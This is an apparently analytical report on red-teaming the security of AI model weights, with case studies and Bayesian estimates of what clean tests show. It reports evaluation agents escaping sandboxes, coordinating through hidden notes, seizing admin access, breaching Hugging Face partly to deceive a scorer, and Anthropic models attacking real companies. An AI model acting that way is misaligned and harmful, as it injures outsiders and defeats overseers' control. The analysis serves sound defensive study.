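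| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Will the helpdesk register a new key for an impostor? |
| Device authorisation | Admit only approved company devices to systems with weights | What can they reach from an infected company laptop? |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Keep weights inside the company's security perimeter | Is any permitted storage location less protected? |
| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Limit the use of stolen credentials | What can they do in an hour, or through an open session? |
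| Network segmentation | Limit movement from less sensitive systems | Which paths lead from an office computer to the weights? |
| Central monitoring | Identify suspicious patterns quickly | How long does it take someone to read an alert and act? |
| Approved network locations only | Make stolen credentials useless from elsewhere | Can they work from inside an approved location? |

The appendix does not cover any of these questions. It also omits the bandwidth limit, so readers cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The combination of controls is sensible, but CISA's testers often used employees' computers and the organisation's management software. Rules about devices and network locations would have done little to stop them once they were inside.

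Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists the same ten controls and the same exclusions. Its section on weight security has no test results either. It adds the concern that the company occasionally gives the model relatively sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing sensitive data.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a detailed reading by the security blogger at ai.rud.is, finds that the report again lists ten controls and still leaves state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. The blogger's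 account of the appendix mentions no penetration-test result.

Anthropic's redactions to its notes on the ten controls have increased. In February, it redacted only one note, about two-person approval, and cited public safety. The April update has a redaction at the same point but cites intellectual property. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but not whether it is a brief maintenance exception or a way to reach the weights.

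Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and attackers' skills are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through legitimate access. If Anthropic is right, even a good test result from 2025 would be weak evidence about security in 2027.

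### Results it publishes about other risks

Anthropic publishes results from some security tests. In February, it reported that a supervisor model, which looks for harmful actions by the company's own AI systems, caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 testing this kind of internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

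Anthropic also disclosed a real breach, including the kind of timings that would be useful for simulated ones. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. They could use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not get the weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the two weeks of access suggest that it was slow to detect the breach.

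The clearest contrast with weight security is a red-team goal that Anthropic completed in October 2026 for classifiers, which are programs that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past such defences. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the goal's wording from 19 February 2026, which said the company would build an internal method that matched or exceeded all the bounty participants combined. A report would judge success by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

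Anthropic then built an automated system and compared it with the best human entries across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, 24 comparisons in all. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

Anthropic was unusually open in setting and reporting this goal, though it judged its own success. The February test also relied on judgement, and its wording did not mention the 24 comparisons. The same system faced the same eight questions three times, so these are not 24 independent trials. A high score means that the attacker has improved, which is a bad sign for the classifiers until Anthropic fixes the weaknesses the attacker found.

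A similar comparison would still be valuable for weight theft. Anthropic could have its own testers and an outside team attack identical copies of a storage system with planted weaknesses, then publish how many each team found. That would help with the Pentagon's problem of telling better defences from weaker testers, without revealing how to enter the real system. But building a faithful copy of a training cluster would cost far more than rerunning the same eight questions.

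### The security goal for July 2027

Anthropic's current security goal is less measurable. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements by 1 July 2027, which should make it much harder to compromise the weights or the training process. In October 2026 the company added the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines it runs there, because it is building more of its own data centres.

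Anthropic introduces this goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link. If so, the improvements still unfinished in July 2027 could matter more than the completed ones. Anthropic might finish nine tenths of the list and still leave attackers an easy route to the weights. It would be useful for outside testers to attack the improved systems, and for Anthropic to report the result alongside the number of completed items.

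Anthropic is also working on isolated networks, which RAND and the draft SL5 standard recommend as a defense against the most dangerous attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity, and little attention went to physical security to match. Measuring the effect on productivity is a reasonable first step for a company deciding whether to isolate its systems, but it doesn't show how well the isolation would resist an attack.

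### Other developers

In *Security on the path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI announced a partnership with SpecterOps, which specialises in simulated attacks, to test its corporate, cloud and production environments. OpenAI disclosed more about the tester and the breadth of the exercise than Anthropic did in referring to world-class experts. But the announcement did not include what SpecterOps achieved, so the partnership is evidence that OpenAI looks for weaknesses, but not that its weights are safe.

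Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) matches dangerous capabilities with recommended security levels based on RAND's scale, so an outsider can see roughly which attackers the company thinks each kind of model should resist. The framework doesn't include a test showing that the company has reached any of those levels.

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so no one needs to steal them. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) says that if a model poses critical risks, only a small number of experts should have access to it, and it should be protected against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That qualification makes the commitment hard to test, because a red team can show that it could reach the weights but not that better protection was practicable.

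xAI made the boldest claim of the four. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), it stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This is a statement about an outcome, close to what Anthropic's ASL-3 standard demands, and a simulated attack by a well-funded criminal team could challenge it. xAI did not include the result of one.

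From the four documents, an outsider can learn the name of one testing firm, a few target levels and one claim of success. These details are not enough to rank the developers. A company that describes its testing in detail may have weaker defences than one that discloses little.

### Did Anthropic meet its standard?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The company had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, but the weights also run on machines owned by large cloud companies, where some employees have physical and administrative access. Habryka thought a determined team at such a company could probably take the weights, and that Anthropic's policy made no exception for cloud companies.

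Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, answered that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. The activation report supports part of his answer, as it describes Anthropic's requirement that outside partners have equivalent controls, including code review, protection against insiders and penetration testing.

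Clinton and Habryka were partly addressing different questions. Clinton described where the controls apply, while Habryka doubted that they would work against people who run the hardware. Equivalent controls can be in force everywhere and still fail against a technician who can open the server.

The dispute also depends on whether that technician, a cloud company's employee, counts as an insider or as part of a corporate espionage team. Anthropic promised protection against such teams, but the May 2025 revision excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights. Habryka's reading seems more natural for a team working for a rival company, since the standard describes insiders as "internal employees", but the footnote on insiders gives Anthropic some room to disagree.

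A simulated attack could settle the factual part of the dispute, though not what the policy's wording means. Testers would start with a cloud technician's access and try to reach a harmless marker file standing in for the weights. The cloud company would have to agree, and its customers might object to a test on shared hardware. If the testers reached the marker, Clinton's assurance about coverage would be true but of little comfort. If they failed after a serious attempt, Habryka's case would be weaker, though a better team might still succeed.

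### Secrecy and evidence

Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to keep details of its current defences from attackers. The second reason is a good one for withholding much of a red-team report. For example, knowing the exact bandwidth limit would help an attacker calculate how slowly to copy the weights to avoid raising an alarm. Even an old report could help an attacker if the company reused the design elsewhere.

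This kind of secrecy works better against outsiders than insiders. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Wide access lets employees notice if the public version is misleading, but an employee recruited by an attacker could pass on the redacted details.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a short summary of results. Anthropic already discloses that it uses hardware keys, hourly logins and a list of approved software, which helps an attacker decide what to prepare for. It would reveal less by stating, for example, that an outside team spent 200 tester-days, started from an employee's laptop, did not reach the weights, and triggered a response on the ninth day. If the team did reach the weights, the company could wait to publish until a retest had confirmed the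 fix.

A stronger objection is that publishing results would encourage developers to choose easy tests, as a public ranking of banks would encourage banks to do. Readers could spot the most obvious cases if developers also published each test's scope and the access the red team started with, but only someone who saw the test could judge how hard the team tried.

A further weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the developer decides what to leave out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says he was once sceptical of these reports but now values them because they contain alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal. His approval rests on the assumption that the company is not omitting the worst of it. Anthropic has published embarrassing facts. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, discloses that its own models accessed real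 computer systems without authorisation. This is some evidence of candour, but victims and outside evaluators can reveal such incidents, whereas the company can keep a failed test of weight security secret.

An outside reviewer could reduce this problem without giving attackers the details. METR has already done this kind of review for other risks. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on AI systems that automate research, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) it tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Anthropic (2025) had also asked METR whether the redactions in an earlier report on sabotage by AI models were appropriate.

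For weight security, a reviewer would need the red team's full report, the defenders' logs and the list of unfixed findings. The reviewer would also need experience in breaking into large networks, which is a different skill from evaluating AI models. The reviewer could then publish an opinion on whether the test was serious, whether the redacted caveats describe a likely route to the weights and whether the company's summary is fair.

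Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, which gives the company less control over who examines the report. According to thezvi, the trust had not used this power for the August report.

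## AI agents as attackers and testers

People carried out all the tests described so far, and their time is expensive. AI agents, models that use software tools and work through long tasks without a person directing each step, can now do part of this work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked the company's network without anyone having planned it, which in effect tested its defences.

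### The break-out at OpenAI

ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes how agents got out. The sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials other people had left exposed. They used these to begin breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

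An unreleased research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and copied four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two groups found 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack.

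OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents:

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another in the package service and reached the internet through it | One team saw some of this in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it |
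| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Found a new way out and broke into Hugging Face | Network controls blocked one attempt to get out; OpenAI reports no alert |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the evaluation |
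| 20 July | None reported | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one that OpenAI failed to act on. The tool worked, somebody read the alert and the diagnosis was correct, but the evaluation continued. A developer's detection record therefore needs to include both alerts that nobody read and alerts that staff understood but dismissed.

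Staff were also slow to stop the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys), including credentials for the monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That would be enough time to copy a two-terabyte model at one gigabit per second.

### What OpenAI disclosed about weights

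OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether the agents reached model weights, tried to, or could have with the access they gained. It mentions weights only when describing the clean-up. By 23 July, it had shut down the family of research models involved and locked down their weights. It also moved saved copies of these models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

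These measures don't show whether the weights were exposed, because OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just attacked another company, even if no one could have stolen it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promises tighter control of access to weights, but it cites its next model's capabilities as a further reason for the new safeguards.

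OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but this assurance doesn't cover weights. The cluster that the agents took over supported the virtual computers used in research, and might have had no path to the weights. The 956 secrets are a greater concern, because a single key to a storage system could be enough to reach the weights. OpenAI could resolve the question without helping an attacker by disclosing whether any of those secrets gave access to a system that held weights.

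The independent review doesn't answer the question either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the ignored alert in June and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, which is the most important part of the incident for weight theft.

### What a planned exercise might have missed

The OpenAI staff who saw the alert in June knew that it came from an evaluation, unlike defenders in a covert exercise, and this seems to have made them less worried. An AI developer that runs hacking evaluations every day has a lot of network activity that looks like an attack, and a real intruder could hide in it. A red team could test this by making its own activity resemble an evaluation and recording whether anyone investigates.

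The agents also accidentally retested OpenAI's repairs. On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared password from new research jobs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. They restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route, which a retest of only the original flaw would have missed.

On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. The web shell in CISA's third test had created a similar opening. OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

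A red-team contract would probably have prohibited much of the route because it passed through public services and another company's live systems. The incident shows that such a route can work, which a test confined to OpenAI's own network could not have shown.

### A poor measure of resistance to a state

The agents were trying to score well on ExploitGym. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Stealing OpenAI's weights would not have improved their scores, so the lack of any reported theft is not evidence that the agents were unable to steal them.

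The agents also started inside OpenAI's research environment with permission to run code, as in an assumed-breach test. A state would first have to get in, perhaps by recruiting an employee or compromising a supplier.

In other respects, a state group would be more dangerous than the agents, because it would try to leave fewer traces and could wait months between steps. The agents were noisy enough to crash a service, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

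But the agents had some advantages that a state might lack. They ran on an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, and some could use far more computing effort than OpenAI's customers can buy. The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's research environment was weak in July, but it does not establish where the company falls on RAND's scale.

One of OpenAI's main fixes would help little against a state attacker. The company now monitors its agents' written reasoning more widely, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That result is less impressive because OpenAI tuned the monitors with knowledge of the incident. More importantly, OpenAI can read the reasoning only of agents it runs. If a foreign intelligence service ran agents on its own machines, OpenAI would see only what they did on OpenAI's network.

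### A simulated network with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI attackers under controlled conditions. Its range "The Last Ones" is a practice network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run stops after 100 million tokens.

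AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported higher counts for both companies' models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) added two models whose weights anyone can download.

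| Model | Complete attacks | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in May | Slightly behind the first Mythos Preview in the first report |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Also completed a second range, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | None reported | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
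| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | None reported | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The rise from three to six could therefore be due to chance, although the newer version's success on the second range suggests a real improvement.

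AISI's caveats matter more than the counts. The model starts with access to the network, and the experts who built the range made sure it contained a path through. Nobody defends the network, and the model incurs no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, and that its performance against well-defended ones was unknown. A developer's weight store should be much harder to reach. AISI says it is building ranges with active defences.

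The attack on Hugging Face partly fills this gap, because the agents faced a live company with its own security team. They still obtained administrator-level access and private data. But OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies connected it to OpenAI's models. Defenders can evidently limit the damage even when they respond too late to prevent all of it.

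### Cheap attempts

AISI put the cost of one full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could afford 11 runs with Opus. None of these models finished the range, and AISI gives no price for Mythos Preview. Still, RAND classifies attackers by people, time and money, and an attacker with capable agents needs fewer people for the same work. A developer that records only tester-days would badly understate the effort in a test by AI agents, so it should also record the model, the number of runs and the token limit.

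If ten independent runs each have a 30 percent chance of success, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But runs by the same model are not fully independent, because they share its weaknesses. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. More runs will not help if a model cannot perform a necessary step at all.

Each attempt on a defended network also gives defenders a chance to notice it, so an attacker cannot repeat attempts there as freely as on a practice range, although the developer's own testers can.

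Frequent testing helps most with coverage. OpenAI says a security gap often appears by accident, when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Occasional tests by people will miss most such gaps, but agents could check the routes to a weight store after every change. OpenAI is working towards continuous red-teaming by its own models, but in August this was mostly a plan, as it was still carrying out the first assessments through its existing red-team process.

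AI testers also need closer checking than people do:

- An agent may refuse to attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's smaller hacking tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again. If nobody checks for refusals, they look like successful defence.
- An agent may cheat. Most of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident could produce the secret "flag" that was supposed to prove they had solved the task, because they had worked out from public code how to generate it. A marker file placed beside model weights should therefore contain a random value that the tester can't calculate or find elsewhere.
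- A run may end too early. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit, so a failed run may show only that the model needed a larger budget.

### How quickly a clean result ages

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents broke out, but the tests did not find the flaws that the agents later used. OpenAI has not published its testing methods.

A clean result can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers' tools improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year and about 200-fold in the three years that European banking rules allow between tests. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and its longest tasks are already too easy to measure the newest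 models well. But even a much slower rate would be a reason to give each clean result an expiry date.

The choice of AI model for testing affects how long the result remains useful. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a developer that tests with one learns what ordinary criminals can already try. A developer that tests with the best closed model gets perhaps four to seven months to fix what the model finds before criminals have a similar tool. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. A state that can build or steal an equally capable model may not have to wait.

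### Anthropic's tests of its own isolation

On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that since developing Mythos Preview it had used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes where it trains and evaluates models. It said it was also having unreleased models try to escape from its virtualisation software, which separates a virtual computer from the physical machine underneath. This is a sensible place to test, since in July OpenAI's agents got from their sandbox to its host machine.

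Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or whether any model escaped. It did publish the results of a separate review, which used automated monitors to search records of its recent internal evaluations. The company found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside systems in evaluations that used its sandbox tools. Models did exploit several configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. The review is weaker evidence than a deliberate test, because many of the models had no reason to try to escape.

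Agents could test other changes more directly. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Every week, agents could log in through each remaining type of account and try to send out a harmless file. Anthropic could then publish how often the agents succeeded without disclosing which accounts they used.

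### A badly drawn boundary

Tests by AI agents can also harm outsiders. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment built by a partner company, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the hidden flag.

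The three models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
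- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. A human tester who found a real company instead of a fictional one would probably have called the client. The models could have stopped too, but only one did, and when Anthropic later replayed parts of that run, the model usually continued its attack.

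In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it revised this explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

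A written scope cannot be the only barrier between an AI tester and the rest of the internet. Clearer instructions do help, and Opus 4.7 continued much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But making the environment look more real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and that model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to check that it is off before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task has a solution, state which systems are off limits and stop any run that crosses the boundary. Some tests of weight security need wider access, for instance to a cloud company's machines. In that case, the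 developer would have to get the cloud company's consent and block the testers' access to other customers' systems before the first run.

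## How far a test result should change an estimate of theft risk

Suppose an AI developer hires a red team to attack its weight store for three months, and the team fails. The developer has some reason to feel safer, but how much depends mainly on how likely the team was to succeed if a way in existed. The calculations below use only illustrative inputs, because nobody has measured the real values at an AI developer.

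### One test

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In this example, the initial estimate is an 80 percent chance that the weights are "reachable", meaning that the attacker the developer worries about could get to them. If the weights are reachable, the testers have a 30 percent chance of getting to them. If they are not, the testers have a 2 percent chance of an apparent success, for instance because the marker file had weaker protection than the weights.

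It helps to imagine 1,000 developers in this position. The weights are reachable at 800 of them, where testers succeed 240 times and fail 560 times. At the other 200, testers succeed 4 times and fail 196 times. Of the 756 developers whose testers failed, 560 have reachable weights:

560 / (560 + 196) = 74 percent

A failed red-team attempt lowers the estimated probability that the weights are reachable only from 80 to 74 percent. A successful attempt raises it from 80 to 98 percent, because the weights are reachable in 240 of the 244 cases where an attempt succeeds.

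The failure changes so little because these testers would probably have failed anyway. Testers who succeed 90 percent of the time when the weights are reachable would fail at only 80 of the 800 developers, and their failure would lower the estimate to 29 percent. The starting estimate matters as well:

| Starting estimate | After the 30 percent testers fail | After the 90 percent testers fail | After the 30 percent testers succeed |
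|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2% | 79% |
| 50% | 42% | 9% | 94% |
| 80% | 74% | 29% | 98% |
| 95% | 93% | 66% | Over 99% |

There is no good way to measure the starting estimate of theft risk. RAND notes that organisations that spent heavily on security have still suffered severe breaches, including US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. This is a reason to start with a high estimate when the attacker is a state. But a list of victims leaves out the organisations that resisted attacks, so we cannot tell from it whether the right figure is 50 or 95 percent.

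The testers' chance of success is easier to estimate, because the developer can have them attack copies of the storage system with planted weaknesses. If they got into three of ten copies, their estimated success rate would be 30 percent, but with so few trials the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 percent. A failed test would then leave the 80 percent estimate somewhere between 59 and 79 percent. Another limitation is that the developer can plant only the kinds of weakness its staff have thought of.

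A success is weaker evidence when the testers received help. If that help raised the chance of a misleading success from 2 to 20 percent and changed nothing else, a success would raise the estimate to 86 percent instead of 98 percent.

Selective disclosure can make a clean test, one in which the testers fail, almost worthless to outsiders. Suppose a developer runs three independent tests with the weaker testers and announces a clean result if it gets one. Even if the weights are reachable, at least one test will be clean 97 percent of the time. A reader who knows this should respond to the announcement by lowering the 80 percent estimate that the weights are reachable by less than half a percentage point.

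The chance that someone steals the weights is lower than the chance that they are reachable, because theft also requires an attacker to try, which no test can predict, and to succeed. If there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker makes a serious attempt this year, and a 60 percent chance that the attempt works if the weights are reachable, the risk of theft this year is 24 percent before the test and 22 percent after the weaker testers fail.

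### Five clean tests

Repeating the test should help. Suppose five teams attack the weight store and all fail. If each had the same chance p of success, and the tests were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be (1 − p)^5. The highest value of p that would still produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

Even after five clean tests, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that similar teams succeed less than 45 percent of the time. It would take 29 clean tests to bring this limit below 10 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. At the three-year interval that is normal for European banks, 29 tests would take more than 80 years.

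Five real tests would not be independent, so they would provide weaker evidence than five independent tests. Testing firms hire from the same pool of people and use many of the same published methods. The developer may also exclude the same systems from every test. A method that no team knows, or that the contract forbids, will be missing from all five tests.

Suppose that half of all reachable weight stores have an ordinary way in, which each team finds 60 percent of the time. The other half have only an extraordinary way in, such as a zero-day, which these teams never find. A single team succeeds 30 percent of the time on average, but the chance that five teams all fail at a reachable store is 51 percent, compared with 17 percent if the tests were independent.

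Five independent failures would lower the starting estimate of 80 percent to 43 percent, while five related failures of this kind would lower it only to 69 percent. Further failures of the same kind would hardly lower it more, because they mostly confirm that there is no ordinary way in. If misleading successes never happen, no number of such failures can bring the estimate below 67 percent.

A developer that can afford five tests should make them as different as possible, for instance by giving each team a different starting point.

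### Sixty person-weeks against five thousand

Counting tests ignores their size. A red team of five working for 12 weeks puts in 60 person-weeks. Suppose that each person-week has the same small chance r of success, whatever happened in the weeks before. The chance of no success in 60 person-weeks is then about e^(−60r). The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean result is:

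r = ln(20) / 60 = 0.05 per person-week

RAND's upper limit for a standard state operation is 100 people working for a year, or about 5,000 person-weeks. At a rate of 0.05 successes per person-week, a campaign of that size would be expected to succeed 250 times, so theft could be almost certain despite the clean test.

To hold the state's chance to 10 percent, the rate would have to be below 0.000021 per person-week. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 142,000 clean person-weeks, or some 2,800 people attacking the developer for a year without a single success. Under these assumptions, the developer always needs about 28 times as much clean testing as the campaign it wants to rule out:

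| Attacker's campaign | Clean person-weeks needed to hold its chance to 10% | Highest chance still possible after 60 clean person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 person-weeks | 57 | 10% |
| 4 person-weeks (one professional for a month) | 114 | 18% |
| 130 person-weeks (ten people for three months) | 3,700 | Over 99% |
| 5,000 person-weeks (100 people for a year) | 142,000 | Almost 100% |

A respectable three-month test can put a useful upper limit on the risk of theft by an amateur, who would spend about two person-weeks on an attack, but not on the risk from even a small criminal group.

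This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate, which can be wrong in either direction. Testers usually try the easiest routes first. Once they run out of ideas, their fiftieth week may be much less productive than their first, and the same could be true of an attacker with similar skills. A 5,000 person-week campaign would then be less likely to succeed than the constant rate implies.

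But stealing weights usually takes several steps in order, which has the opposite effect. Suppose a theft takes 180 person-weeks on average. If it were a single step with a constant rate of success, a 60-person-week test would have a 28 percent chance of succeeding. If it took four such steps averaging 45 person-weeks each, the same test would have only a 5 percent chance, while an attacker with 360 person-weeks would have a 96 percent chance.

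### Models of time to compromise

Engineers have tried to replace the single rate with something closer to how attackers work. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimated how long an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one component of an industrial control system. They distinguished three situations:

- The component has a known flaw and the attacker already has an exploit, a working method of using it. This takes one working day on average.
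- The component has a known flaw but the attacker has no exploit ready. Finding or writing one takes 5.8 days per flaw tried, and some flaws may be beyond the attacker's skill.
- The attacker has to wait for a new flaw or discover one. New flaws appear at a constant rate, one every 30.42 days on average.

In the first situation, skill determines how many exploits the attacker has ready. The chance of having a suitable one is 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the 9,447 flaws then in a public database. McQueen and colleagues assumed that a novice has 50 exploits and an expert has 450. For a component with ten known flaws, the novice would have a suitable exploit 5 percent of the time and the expert 38 percent.

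In the third situation, the expected time is (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days, where f is the share of flaws that the attacker can exploit. An expert who can exploit all of them needs about 21 days. A novice who can exploit 15 percent needs about 193 days, nine times as long. If that ratio held for a weight store, 60 person-weeks of testing by novices without a successful attack would provide only about as much evidence as six or seven by experts. A developer that adds up person-weeks without recording the testers' skill could badly overstate its evidence.

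These figures are based on little data, as McQueen and colleagues acknowledge. They took the novice's 50 exploits from a public website and assumed that the number grows with skill. The shares of exploitable flaws come from one expert's judgement of 20 flaws. They chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily", after an experiment in which two non-professionals needed about four hours. They modelled a single component, but a thief would normally have to get through several.

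The assumption that people discover flaws at a constant rate has some support, since earlier research on operating systems could not reject it. But it applies only when the attacker has to wait for a new flaw. An attacker who already has a suitable exploit needs about a day, and the 5,000 person-week calculation leaves out this case.

Zero-days are the most important shortcut of this kind. In McQueen and colleagues' model, new flaws appear at the same rate for everyone, so no attacker starts with a private stock, but a state may well have one. In a 2012 study, Tudor Dumitraș used data from 11 million computers and found that 18 zero-day attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of 8 months. He regards these durations as minimums. An attacker could therefore use a typical zero-day before, during and after a 12-week test without the testers ever learning of it.

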